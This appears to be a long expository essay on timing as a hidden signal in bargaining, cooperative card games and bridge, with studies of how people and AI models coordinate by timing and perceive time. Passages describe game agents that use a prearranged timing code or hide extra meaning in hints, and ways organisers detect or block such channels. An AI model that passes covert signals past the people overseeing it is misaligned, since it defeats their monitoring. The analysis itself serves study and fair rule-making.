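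In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) tested whether people do this. In each round, a seller offered an item to a buyer. Only the buyer knew the item's value, a random number from 0 to 100. If the buyer refused, the seller made one more offer, but a deal then was worth only 80 percent as much to both.

They first worked out why honest timing should not last. In a simplified version of the game, suppose buyers who value the item above the first price always take their time, and the others always refuse quickly. The seller would then do best to open at 62.5 and drop the price to 31.25 after a quick refusal. A buyer who values the item at 81.25 would gain 18.75 by accepting the first offer, but could gain 0.8 × (81.25 − 31.25) = 40 by refusing quickly. Honest timing would be stable only if waiting for the second stage destroyed more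 than 62 percent of a deal's value.

In the first experiment, 90 people played 20 rounds in which buyers' decision times were hidden and 20 in which they were visible. Some started with hidden times and others with visible ones. Every decision phase lasted 11 seconds. When times were visible, the seller saw a message as soon as the buyer decided, but learned the decision only at the end.

After each set of rounds, everyone played the seller and made offers in response to recorded refusals from those rounds. They could see how long each refusal had taken. These extra offers did not affect the original buyers' earnings.

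The second experiment had 66 participants. After a set of rounds in which decision times were hidden, participants again made new offers to recorded buyers, but now the screen displayed each buyer's decision time as a number, which made it hard to overlook. They then took the role of buyer and chose which of two recorded situations they would rather be in.

Buyers refused more slowly the more they valued the item and the lower the price was. This was true in every condition, including when sellers could see the buyers' response times.

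Whether participants exploited the timing information depended on whether they noticed it. In the second experiment, 57 of the 66 participants tended to make higher new offers to slower buyers. In the first experiment, sellers did the same in the second half but not in the first. People who had visible times from the start behaved as if timing didn't matter. Those who began with hidden times did use timing after one new line in the instructions told them that the seller would see when the buyer decided.

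Buyers disguised their hesitation under the same conditions. In the first experiment, they decided faster when sellers could see their decision times, but only in the second half. In the second experiment, participants preferred situations with a quick refusal, which shows that they understood its advantage.

The disguise was only partial, perhaps because a buyer who rushes is more likely to accept a bad offer or refuse a good one. Sellers still benefited from seeing the times.

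| Average earnings, second half of the first experiment | Times hidden | Times visible |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers, after a refusal | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Buyers | 21.1 | 18.4 |

The difference for sellers is statistically significant, but the difference for buyers is borderline. Sellers also gained in the second experiment, earning 14.1 after a refusal when the times were on the screen and 11.6 when they were not. But when participants in the first experiment made new offers to recorded buyers who had never been visible, those who watched the times earned no more than sellers had earned without them. Knowing that hesitation is informative may not help much if people have to judge its length by eye.

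In a separate survey of 179 people who bargain, 44 percent said they pay attention to how long the other person takes to respond. Konovalov and Krajbich also cite records of millions of eBay negotiations from 2012 and 2013, in which even experienced sellers accepted good offers quickly and poor ones slowly. Experience therefore doesn't seem to stop people from revealing information through their timing.

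Some people can avoid leaking information by fixing the time of their answer in advance. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that an employer who doesn't want to reveal how keen they are on a candidate could announce beforehand when they will decide.

### Teams whose members pay differently for time

Partners who want the same outcome can also conflict over timing if one of them loses more by waiting. Suppose Ana and Ben play *The Mind* with one card each and a tempo of half a second per number. Both lose 100 points for any mistake. Ana also loses 3 points for every second she holds her card, while Ben loses nothing by waiting.

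Ana has the 20. If she follows the rule, she waits 9 seconds on average, counting the rounds in which Ben plays first, and loses about 27 points. If she plays at once, she has a 19 percent chance of making a mistake and loses 19 points on average. But Ben loses 19 points on average too, so the pair loses 38 instead of 27. Ana gains by hurrying because Ben bears half the loss from her mistakes, while she alone bears the loss from her waiting.

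If they add up all their losses and split them equally, Ana's share is about 14 points when she waits and 19 when she hurries, so she now prefers to follow the rule. Sharing the losses from delay gives the partners identical payoffs again, which gives them a reason to time their actions honestly. The team should then choose its tempo based on the total loss that waiting causes its members.

When everyone wants to go second, it can help to decide in advance who leads. In the example with the two firms, suppose firm A always invests as soon as it has an opportunity and firm B follows only if A invests. A expects 10, as before, and B expects 12.8. Neither gains by changing its behaviour, and together they earn 22.8 instead of 20. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, likewise found that when two firms can both free-ride on each other's research and delay investing,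 they behave differently from each other in the equilibrium that is best for the pair.

The choice of leader matters if delay costs the partners different amounts. Suppose waiting a period costs A 20 percent of any profit but costs B only 5 percent. If A leads, A expects 10 and B expects 13.5, for a total of 23.5. If B leads, the total is 21.4. The partner who loses more by waiting should therefore go first if both have equally good information. The follower gets all of the gain, so the leader may want a share of it.

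A team can arrange this only if it knows how much each member loses by waiting, and members may have reasons to hide that. Wagner mentions a model by Décamps and Mariotti in which agents delay investing so that others will believe their costs are high. The others may then stop waiting for them and take the risk themselves.

Honest partners can also misread each other when they don't know how strongly the other wants to hurry or wait. In the forecasting game, Ben takes an action after 2 seconds to mean that Ana's number is 0.8. But if she has an unusually strong reason to hurry and waits only half as long for every number, an action after 2 seconds means her number is 0.6. If he sees only when she acts, he will forecast 1.3 when the sum is 1.1. He can correct for a stable difference by calibrating over several rounds. If her reason to hurry changes from one round to the next, earlier rounds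 won't help him tell whether she acted early because her number was high or because she was in a hurry.

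## How people and AI models coordinate by timing

Yang and colleagues used their screen version of *The Mind* to test whether people and AI models adjust to a partner's timing over the course of a game, and which rule for waiting best describes their play.

### The players and their partners

Each player's partner was a computer program. Four of the five programs followed the linear or the Bayesian rule, each with or without calibration, and started at a tempo of half a second per card number. The fifth ignored its cards and decided whether to play once a second, as if by tossing a coin.

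The researchers drew the hands for ten games in advance and paired each game with each of the five kinds of partner. Three people played each of the 50 combinations, so 150 took part, 30 with each kind of partner. Participants had to answer three questions about the rules correctly before starting, and the best performers earned up to two dollars extra for speed and accuracy.

Three AI models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) each played every combination once, in real time and on the same web page the people used. They played as computer-use agents, which operate a graphical interface through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

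Ten language models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-6 Astra, played through text alone. Language models receive nothing between messages, so the researchers divided the game into steps. At each step, the model received a message giving its hand, the highest card played, the number of cards its partner still held, the five most recent plays and the seconds since the last correct play. It had to answer with one word, PLAY or WAIT. If it answered WAIT, the game clock advanced by one second, and if the partner had not played, the model received an updated message. A model that answered WAIT six times and then PLAY had waited six seconds on the game clock, however long it took to compute its answers.

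### Success and speed

Yang and colleagues measured how long each game took and what share of its 110 cards the pair played without an error. The strongest text-prompted models matched people, and some played more accurately and faster than people did in their most efficient games. Computer-use agents could be as accurate as people but took much longer.

The speeds of people and text-prompted models are hard to compare because the game clock stopped while a model computed its answer. The clock kept running for computer-use agents. If an agent needs three seconds to take a screenshot, decide and click, a partner with a tempo of half a second per number gets through six card numbers while it does so. Yang and colleagues doubt that this delay explains all of the agents' slowness, since with certain partners the agents hesitated no longer than people did. They suggest that the agents have trouble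 balancing speed against accuracy.

People, computer-use agents and text-prompted models all generally did best with Bayesian partners. Yang and colleagues suggest that players may expect a partner to behave as the Bayesian programs did, but those programs may simply have been better partners.

Suppose each player has one card, and a person holding the 30 always plays it after 8 seconds. A linear partner holding the 20 waits 10 seconds, so the person plays the 30 too early. A Bayesian partner plays the 20 after 1.7 seconds, so the same person, with the same expectations, makes no mistake.

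One could separate the two explanations by pairing each program with a player that behaves the same way with everyone. If that player also does better with the Bayesian programs, the advantage doesn't depend on what players expect. The smallest language models are already close to such a player, because their timing looked random. If they too did better with Bayesian partners, expectations are unlikely to explain the advantage.

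### Which rule fits whose waits

Yang and colleagues compared six statistical models of each game to find out which rule a player's waits resembled. Five correspond to the partner programs. In the sixth, "constant wait", a player waits about the same time whatever the cards are.

For each model they looked for the settings that made the player's behaviour most probable. If the player acted first, they used the probability of acting at about that time, and if the partner acted first, they used the player's survival probability. They then calculated a score called the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which penalises models with more adjustable settings:

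AIC = 2 × number of settings − 2 × ln(highest likelihood)

The lowest score is best. The simplest Bayesian model has four settings and the simplest linear model has two, so the Bayesian model scores lower only if it makes the game at least 7.4 times as probable as the linear model does.

| Players | Rule that fitted best |
|---|---|
| People with random or non-calibrating linear partners | Constant wait |
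| People with the other three partners | Bayesian |
| Larger AI models, in general | Bayesian |
| Smaller language models | Random |
| Llama with 70 billion parameters | Linear |
| GPT-5.6 Luna as a computer-use agent | Constant wait |

The best-fitting rule for people changed with their partner, but for an AI model it was usually the same for all partners. A stricter penalty for complexity selected the same kind of rule in 80 percent of games. In the rest, it selected the random rule or the linear rule without calibration.

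Yang and colleagues conclude that people reason implicitly about probabilities. But the comparison shows only which of six descriptions fits best. The Bayesian description is also more flexible than the partner program of the same name. The program acts when its confidence reaches a threshold, whereas in the fitted model the hazard rate rises smoothly with confidence:

hazard rate = exp(β₀ + β₁ × confidence)

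If β₁ is 4, for example, a player who is 90 percent sure of holding the lower card is about five times as likely to act in the next moment as one who is 50 percent sure.

Only the Bayesian models include the partner's silence and the number of cards the partner holds. A player who thinks only about the odds and learns nothing from silence might therefore still fit a Bayesian model best.

Two more experiments could distinguish these players. In the first, the player's card and the pile stay the same but the partner holds more cards. A linear player would wait as long as before, while a player who considers the odds would wait longer. In the second, the partner becomes twice as fast and the player knows it. A Bayesian player would wait half as long, because silence from a fast partner is stronger evidence, but a player who considers only the odds would wait as long as before.

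When the participants described their strategies after the game, 35 said they waited longer for higher cards, 33 mentioned their partner's timing and only 10 mentioned counting or explicit timing. One reported that if the partner did not play within a reasonable time, their own card was probably lower. This inference from silence needs no calculation of probabilities. Another tried to slow the partner down by pausing between cards, a signal that a calibrating partner would have responded to.

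### Learning during the game

People succeeded more often as the game went on with all five partners, most clearly with the linear partner that did not calibrate. They also tended to speed up with Bayesian partners, though this could be due to chance. Most AI models became either more accurate and slower or faster and less accurate.

When a partner calibrates, that partner may be the one who improves, so Yang and colleagues compared how often each side played too early in the first and last thirds of each player's cards.

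| Player | Calibrating partner | Errors in first third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

Both improvements among people were statistically significant. Their partners' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the people themselves had become better players. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the game, because their success rate also rose with the random partner, whose waits are unrelated to its cards.

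Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 adapted less than people did. The results with the linear partner support this, since human errors fell by a third and GPT-6's hardly changed. But with the Bayesian partner, human errors fell by 27 percent and GPT-6's by 28 percent. People played 30 games and GPT-6 only 10, so chance could more easily hide an improvement of this size in GPT-6's results. GPT-6 also had less room to improve, because it made fewer errors in the first third than people made in the last.

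The messages may also have limited what the models could learn. Each listed only the five most recent plays, whereas the people could remember the whole game. A model therefore had no more evidence about its partner's habits in level 10 than in level 3. Five plays can be enough to estimate a tempo, and the calibrating programs gave 83 percent of the weight to the last five they had observed. But some of the five plays in a message were the model's own.

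### Why human pairs might differ

Yang and colleagues needed to know the partner's strategy, so they did not pair people with each other. If two people change their timing at once, it is hard to tell who is adapting to whom.

Two people might agree on a tempo sooner than a person and a program whose tempo is fixed. Suppose Ana starts at 0.4 seconds per number and Ben at 0.8, and each moves 30 percent of the way towards the other's tempo. After one adjustment they are at 0.52 and 0.68, which shrinks the difference from 0.4 to 0.16. If Ben were a program with a fixed tempo, the difference would shrink only to 0.28.

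But two people could also make each other perform worse, for instance if each speeds up whenever the other does. They might settle on a rule that none of the programs used, or count at the same speed. The experiment shows how people respond to five programs, but it doesn't show which rule two people would develop together.

### Seconds or steps

The text-prompted models may not have been responding to time at all. Yang and colleagues repeated the games with half-second and quarter-second steps, and in another version asked the models to name a waiting time in seconds. A model that understood the situation in terms of time should have waited about equally long in every version, but changing the step could change a model's waits substantially. Larger models were more consistent. GPT-6 played only with one-second steps, so its consistency across step lengths wasn't tested.

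Yang and colleagues suspect that some models respond to how many times they have had to decide. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of answering PLAY at every step. It would wait about 10 seconds on average with one-second steps, 5 seconds with half-second steps, and 2.5 seconds with quarter-second steps. Its partner would see three different tempos, although the model followed the same rule each time.

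In two further versions, the messages gave no times, only a count of the model's WAIT answers. GPT-5.6 Luna waited about as long in these as in some of the versions with seconds. Counting steps, as people do when they silently count to 20, works well as long as every step lasts equally long, but it fails if the steps change length while the partner keeps the same tempo.

### Do language models know how much time has passed?

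Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that language models use the amount of text as a measure of time. They showed six models pairs of answers and asked which had taken longer to write. Without further hints, the models chose the longer text 67 to 92 percent of the time. The researchers then added the exact length of each answer and timestamps that contradicted those lengths. A small Qwen model followed the timestamps in only 13 percent of cases, while a model trained to reason at length did so in 99 percent.

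In another test, models guided a character through a grid towards a hidden bomb, and their reasoning used up time on the bomb's timer. Some models wrote less as the timer ran down. But every message gave the remaining seconds, so they didn't have to track time themselves.

Judging how long a text took to write is different from noticing that time is passing. When a partner in *The Mind* says and does nothing for ten seconds, there is no text to judge. A text-based model learns about the silence only if a program reports it or the model can check a clock.

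Models often fail to act on time limits they are given. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. The negotiators reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they received only the total time at the start, and in 97 of 300 when they also received the remaining seconds at every turn. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was on the number of turns instead, so they were able to negotiate.

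A reminder to act with urgency, without any number, worked even better than the countdown. The models therefore not only needed a clock but also had trouble turning a number of seconds into a decision to accept an offer. In follow-up experiments, Sehgal and colleagues told some models to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves. The table shows how often the negotiators reached a deal.

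| Model | Total time only | Told to keep track of time | Remaining time at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Something that helps one model may therefore do nothing for another. No people took part, so we can't compare the models with human negotiators under the same conditions. The models also knew the speaking rate, so they could estimate the time by counting words, which they couldn't do during a silence.

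*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that 18 models often relied too much or too little on earlier information when deciding whether to use a tool after time had passed between a user's messages. For example, a model might repeat the morning's weather report in the evening instead of checking again.

Models are also poor at judging how long they take to do a task. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to estimate this before and after each task. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated around 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8. Garikaparthi points out that the time also depends on the hardware, the network and how the provider groups requests, none of which the model can see. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer.

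Newer models can do much better if they have a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked AI agents to work on tasks for a given time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time while they worked. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, compared with 4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra worked 12 times as long and Fable 5.1 only about twice as long.

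The agents also estimated how long a finished run had taken. Without time cues, GPT-6 Astra's typical error grew 2.5-fold and Fable 5.1's grew 1.9-fold, so good timing depended partly on information from outside the model.

In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish the task and then explicitly slept. Sleeping wastes the remaining time on a work assignment, but it is a useful skill in *The Mind*. An agent that can read a clock and sleep for exactly ten seconds can measure its partner's wait and control its own, though it still has to decide how long to wait.

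### What an AI system's delay means

People who wait for an AI system have to guess why it is slow. It may be writing a long chain of reasoning, or it may be waiting for a busy server. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports an extreme case on compar:IA, a comparison website run by the French government, where until October 2026 one slow model could hold up the requests of all other visitors. A visitor's delay could therefore be caused by someone else's question to a different model.

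People often interpret a delay as thinking, even when the delay is artificial. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people worked with an assistant whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The researchers set these delays, so their length was unrelated to how hard the model was working. Yet people rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31 percent described it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a poor connection or an inefficient model.

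How people interpret a pause can also depend on the chatbot's role. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who used an emotionally supportive chatbot felt that it was pausing to think about them and their needs. Those who used one that offered expertise described the pause more mechanically, as the effort needed for a good suggestion.

Chen and colleagues studied real delays in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To separate the effect of waiting from that of the answers' content, they looked at days when a model was slow for other visitors too. Answers that took longer for this reason did not win significantly more or fewer votes. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the time until the last one.

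Slower answers made visitors less likely to ask a second question. Each time the wait doubled, the share who did fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23 percent. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

To save money, compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer almost at once instead of generating a new one. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. The same text won 57 percent of decisive votes when visitors watched it being written, but only 29 percent when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often. The two versions differed in how the text appeared as well as how long it took, so we can't attribute the whole difference to speed, but the result does show that people can draw conclusions about an answer's quality from how it arrives.

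We can use Bayes' rule to work out when an AI system's delay is informative about the difficulty of a question. Suppose a model takes 5 seconds to answer easy questions and 20 to answer hard ones, both equally common, and that a busy server makes every answer take four times as long. If the server is busy a quarter of the time, the probability that a 20-second answer comes from a hard question is 75 percent. If the server is busy half of the time, the probability is 50 percent, the same as before the delay was observed, so a 20-second delay gives no information about the question's difficulty.

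An observer who knows how much text the model has written, including its reasoning, can resolve much of this ambiguity. Chen and colleagues measured slowness by comparing each answer's time with the usual time for the same model and amount of text. If an answer is slow because the model has written a lot, the question may have been hard. If it is slow for the amount of text written, the server is a more likely cause.

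### Benchmarks without a clock

Many tests of cooperation leave out clock time. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five. On each turn, a model received a description of the game and chose from a list of legal moves. The best models scored roughly 15 to 18 points out of 25, while experienced people typically score between 18 and 23.

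The descriptions included the turn number but not how long the previous player had taken. Even if a model wrote ten times as much reasoning before a risky hint as before a safe one, its teammates would see only the hint. These scores therefore can't show whether the models would notice a partner's hesitation or reveal information by hesitating themselves.

Leaving out time also affects how we interpret human games. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often Hanabi players would play a wrong card if they relied only on the literal content of the hints and the cards they could see. Pairs of people played wrong cards 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted, and people with AI partners did so 16.4 points less often. Pairs of simple rule-based programs played them about as often as predicted.

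Fukushima and colleagues call this difference the convention gap, because experienced players use conventions to find extra meaning in hints. They calculated it from a record of the order of the actions, which left out the time between them. Their proof that the gap should be zero without such conventions assumes that players use only the information in this record, which excludes a partner's hesitation. If players learned something from each other's pauses, this would have widened the gap, and the effect could not be separated from that of a convention about hints.

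If researchers had the time of each action, they could take plays with the same literal chance of failing and compare those that followed a quick hint with those that followed a slow one. They would still have to rule out that the quick hints were better hints.

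## Whether timing breaks a ban on communication

Hanabi's rules provide hints for communicating, but Eger and Gruss's agents ignored what the hints said and used a timing code. A critic could call this cheating, on the following argument:

1. The rules allow players to communicate only by certain listed messages.
2. A delay that informs a partner is a message, and it isn't on the list.
3. Players who use such delays therefore break the rules.

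### Two meanings of "message"

The argument depends on what counts as a message. If a message is anything that informs a partner, every informative delay is one, but so is much of ordinary play. Eger and Gruss mention a Hanabi move called the "sarcastic discard", in which a player discards a card to show the partner that the partner's own hand contains another copy. A rule against everything informative would ban this move and even the inferences players draw from each other's choices.

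If a message is something a player does *in order to* inform a partner, players can obey a ban on unlisted messages. But then the second premise is true only of deliberate delays, not of hesitations over hard decisions.

Players also can't avoid timing the way they can avoid talking, because they have to act at some moment and anyone watching will know when. A rule can require them to keep a steady pace or to ignore what they notice, but it can't require them to act without any timing.

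### Eger and Gruss's replies

Eger and Gruss give three replies to the charge of cheating. The first is that Hanabi's rules don't mention timing. But as they acknowledge, the rules say that players who follow them closely can communicate only by spending a token on a hint, which excludes timing. A later sentence in the rules supports their case better, because it invites players to set their own rules about communication. Friends can therefore agree to allow a timing code, but in a competition the organisers have to decide for everyone.

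Eger and Gruss's second reply is that people use timing too. If a player draws a card and immediately gets a hint about it, they will interpret the hint differently than if it had come after a hesitation. Eger and Gruss argue that their agents do what people do, only more effectively. This is a good reason not to ban every inference from timing. But a person's hesitation is mostly a cue, whereas the agents followed a code fixed before the game, so the comparison doesn't show that the code is acceptable.

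Finally, they consider the question irrelevant because they set out to study timing as a channel. They did not build the agents to enter the Hanabi competition, and accept that its organisers could justifiably object. This defends the research but doesn't settle whether the agents broke the rules.

Part of the objection to these agents is that they use a private code, which an agent can do without timing. Eger and Gruss describe earlier agents by Cox and colleagues that hid extra information in ordinary hints and averaged 24.87 points out of 25 with five players. Those agents used only the permitted channel, but a stranger could not have understood everything their hints conveyed. A ban on timing signals alone would still allow them, so organisers who object to private codes would have to exclude them along with the agents that use timing.

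### House rules

In *The Mind*, nobody can object to players conveying information by waiting, because they have no other way to put the cards in order. But players can disagree about how to wait. The publisher advises against counting seconds, and one group made this a house rule. Its players had to feel the right moment, and could not replace counting with a ritual that always took the same time.

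A player who counts conveys the same kind of information as one who waits by feel, only more precisely. The ban therefore preserves the difficulty that people play the game for, but it doesn't keep any information secret.

Players of The Gang, a cooperative form of poker, face a similar choice. They may not discuss their cards, and they take numbered tokens to rank their hands from weakest to strongest. A player could reveal a king by holding a token for 13 seconds before putting it back, then reveal the second card the same way. Partners who had agreed on this code would learn the rank of every hidden card. But the code would take the fun out of the game, so players can choose not to use it.

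Teams with no opponents can decide among themselves whether timing breaks a ban on communication. In contract bridge, two pairs compete, so any advantage one pair gains from a hesitation hurts the other.

### What bridge players may do after a hesitation

A deal of bridge begins with an auction, in which players take turns to pass, double or bid for the number of tricks they will try to win. These actions are known as calls. Partners can legitimately learn something about each other's hands from their calls, but the time a player takes to call can reveal more.

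The World Bridge Federation (WBF) revised two of the game's laws from 1 January 2024, as it announced in *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023). Apart from such revisions, the 2017 edition remains in use, and Bridge Great Britain's regulations for matches in 2027 still refer to it.

Under the revised *Law 73* (2024), partners may communicate only through their calls and the cards they play, and must make these without intentional haste or hesitation. A player who varies the pace unintentionally commits no offence, but their partner must carefully avoid taking advantage of it. Opponents may draw conclusions from the variation at their own risk, but a player may not try to mislead them, for instance by hesitating before playing the only card they hold in a suit.

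The laws of bridge restrict the partner who observes an honest hesitation, not the player who hesitated. WBF's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019) explains that the infraction occurs when the partner chooses an action that the hesitation suggested over a reasonable alternative.

Law 16, which the Polish bridge union PZBS publishes as *Authorized and Unauthorized Information*, contains the test. A tournament director can adjust the score after a hesitation if the offending side gained an advantage and three conditions hold:

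1. The hesitation was unmistakable.
2. It demonstrably suggested the partner's action over another one.
3. The other action was a "logical alternative", which means that a significant proportion of comparable players would seriously consider it and some might choose it.

*Spring Nationals Open Teams Appeal #1* (Yuen, 2013) reports a case from Australia that met all three. South paused, then bid six hearts, a contract to win 12 of the 13 tricks. North raised to seven hearts, a contract to win all 13, and the pair succeeded. Their opponents argued that the pause had shown North that no important card was missing. If South had bid six hearts promptly, North might have worried that one was missing.

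The director gave North's hand and the auction to three top players, and all three passed instead of bidding seven. Passing was therefore a logical alternative, and the director reduced the pair's score from 1,510 to 1,010, the score for bidding six hearts and winning 13 tricks.

North and South appealed, saying that North's hand justified the raise regardless of South's pace. The committee found this convincing but still upheld the ruling, because the test is what comparable players would do, not what North would have done. Yuen stresses that nobody had acted unethically. A player who needs to think is allowed to hesitate, but their partner may then be barred from an action the partner would have taken anyway.

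In other cases, one of the conditions was not met. The United States Bridge Federation (USBF) describes a match played with a virtual screen, which showed South's and West's calls together to the players on the other side. South took 36 seconds, partly to ask about a double, and West took 72. West's partner could tell only that the two calls had taken 108 seconds in all. The director and the appeals committee concluded that West's hesitation was not unmistakable.

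In the USBF's *2023 Open United States Bridge Championship* (2023), everyone the director asked agreed that North had been the slow player, taking 46 seconds to double. But two players who considered what the pause meant said North could have had many conflicting reasons for it. The committee voted two to one to let the result stand. The dissenter thought the pause showed that North had been considering something other than a double.

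Even a long pause may make no difference to the score. USBF's *2025 Open United States Bridge Championship* (2025) describes a player who took 2 minutes and 32 seconds to bid four spades, and whose partner then went on to a higher contract. The committee agreed that the pause suggested looking for a better contract. But all five players the director consulted would have gone on to a contract for at least 12 tricks, so stopping at four spades was not a logical alternative.

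The test relies heavily on small polls. The WBF recommends asking at least five players and notes that in a group of five, one changed opinion shifts the result by 20 percentage points. In USBF's *2021 Mixed USBC USA2 Stage 1* (2021), a director adjusted a score after a 110-second pause, partly because two of the five players polled would have made a different play. The committee restored the original result because it distrusted the poll.

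### What a rule can detect

These cases separate three things that the cheating argument treats alike: drawing an inference from an unavoidable pause, pausing to inform, and agreeing on a code in advance. The laws of bridge forbid partners to do any of these, but a player who couldn't avoid pausing isn't at fault. The laws have always treated agreed codes most severely. Before the 2024 revision, Law 73 called them "the gravest possible offense", as quoted in the WBF's commentary.

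Directors can often establish how long a pause lasted, but its purpose is much harder to determine. In South Africa, for example, SABF's *Regulations for Bidding and Entering Scores* (2023) state that directors have access to the recorded time of each call.

The revised Law 89, printed with Law 73, allows officials to treat a statistically significant correlation between a player's behaviour and their cards as grounds for finding wrongdoing, whether or not the partner responded. This needs care when the behaviour is timing, because the time a player honestly spends thinking also correlates with their cards.

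Suppose a player has a hard decision with half of their strong hands but only a tenth of their weak ones. If hard decisions take 10 seconds and easy ones take 3, the player averages 6.5 seconds with strong hands and 3.7 with weak ones, without trying to signal anything. An investigator should therefore compare decisions of similar difficulty. If the player's easy decisions take 3 seconds with either kind of hand, difficulty explains the whole difference in the averages. But if easy decisions take 5 seconds with strong hands and 3 with weak ones, something besides difficulty is affecting the player's timing.

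| Behaviour | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Inferring from an unavoidable pause | The partner's choices change with the length of the pause |
| Pausing in order to inform | Pauses depend on the cards even when decisions are equally hard |
| Agreeing on a code | Partners use an arbitrary code correctly from the start, or a record of the agreement exists |

Improvised signals are the hardest to detect. If a player needs four seconds to think but deliberately waits six, a single delay looks like ordinary hesitation, and the player may not repeat it often enough for a pattern to emerge.

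Computer programs are easier to investigate than people. An organiser can read a program such as Eger and Gruss's and find the table that assigns a message to each delay. Agents that learned their behaviour may have no such table, but an experimenter can repeat a move with different delays and see whether the partner responds differently. This test shows whether the partner uses timing, but not whether the first agent meant to inform it.

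### Fixed response times

Organisers can also prevent timing from revealing much. In bridge, a skip bid is a bid higher than it needs to be. After one, the American Contract Bridge League requires the next player to wait about ten seconds while appearing to study their hand, according to its *Proper procedure following a skip bid*.

Berwick Bridge Club (2015) explains that without an enforced pause, players with nothing to say used to pass quickly, players with a fairly good hand hesitated and then passed, and players with a good hand bid. The pause makes the two kinds of pass look the same.

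The ten-second pause makes easy decisions take as long as moderately hard ones. Players also have to look as if they are thinking during the pause, because a player who is visibly idle reveals that the decision was easy. A partner will still notice if a decision takes 25 seconds.

The pause must end at the same time whatever the player decides. If an organiser instead adds five seconds to every response, partners can subtract them. USBF's *2025 USBCs Appeal 2* (2025) describes an electronic system that gave players five seconds to cancel a call. One player's pass came exactly five seconds after the previous call, which suggested that the player had clicked instantly.

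### Random delays

If some decisions take too long for a fixed response time, an organiser can add a random delay to each response. Suppose Ben takes 2 seconds over an easy decision and 6 over a hard one, and the two are equally common. Without an added delay, Ana can tell from his pause whether the decision was easy or hard, which is one bit of information.

Now suppose a computer adds a delay of between 0 and 10 seconds, with every length equally likely. Ana sees his move after 2 to 12 seconds if the decision was easy and after 6 to 16 if it was hard. If the move appears before 6 seconds, she knows the decision was easy, and if it appears after 12, she knows it was hard. Any time in between is equally likely in both cases, so it leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

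An easy decision appears before 6 seconds 40 percent of the time, and a hard one appears after 12 seconds just as often. An observer can therefore tell the difficulty from the pause 40 percent of the time and learns nothing from it otherwise, so the pause carries 0.4 bits on average.

| Longest added delay | Average added delay | Information in Ben's pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 bit |
| 10 s | 5 s | 0.4 bits |
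| 20 s | 10 s | 0.2 bits |
| 40 s | 20 s | 0.1 bits |

With random delays, halving the information means doubling the average delay, and no finite delay removes the information completely. A fixed response time would work better here. If the computer released every move after exactly 6 seconds, Ana would learn nothing from the timing, and Ben's moves would arrive only 2 seconds later on average. Random delays make more sense when nobody knows how long the slowest decision will take.

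Repetition also weakens the protection. Suppose Ben makes five decisions that are either all easy or all hard, and Ana wants to know which. With added delays of up to 20 seconds, each pause has a 20 percent chance of revealing the answer, so the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

Random delays protect even less against a deliberate code. With the same added delays, Ben could wait either 2 seconds or 23, and Ana would never confuse the two. The organiser would also have to limit Ben's thinking time.

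Bridge tournaments with physical screens use a similar remedy. Players pass their calls under the screen on a tray, and tournament regulations encourage them to vary how long they wait before sending it back. The partner on the other side then can't tell whether the tray was late because a player was thinking. But players can also signal with the tray itself, and according to The Spectator, one pair exposed in a 2015 cheating scandal had conveyed information through its position.

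### Hidden times and turn-based play

An experimenter who wants to hide the time of each move from the partner needs a program that collects the moves and releases them at set times. Leaving timestamps off the screen is not enough if moves appear as soon as players make them. Holding moves back slows the game and rules out tasks that need quick reactions. The experimenter can still keep a private record of when each move was made.

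If the players are programs, the experimenter may also have to remove their access to clocks. Eger and Gruss note that security researchers have proposed this for computer systems, but that programs can measure time in other ways, such as by counting how often they repeat a simple operation.

Turn-based play can make the seconds between moves irrelevant, but players can then wait by passing. This would make *The Mind* trivial, because each player could wait as many turns as the number on their card. The 20 would be played after 20 turns and the 55 after 55, without anyone needing a sense of time.

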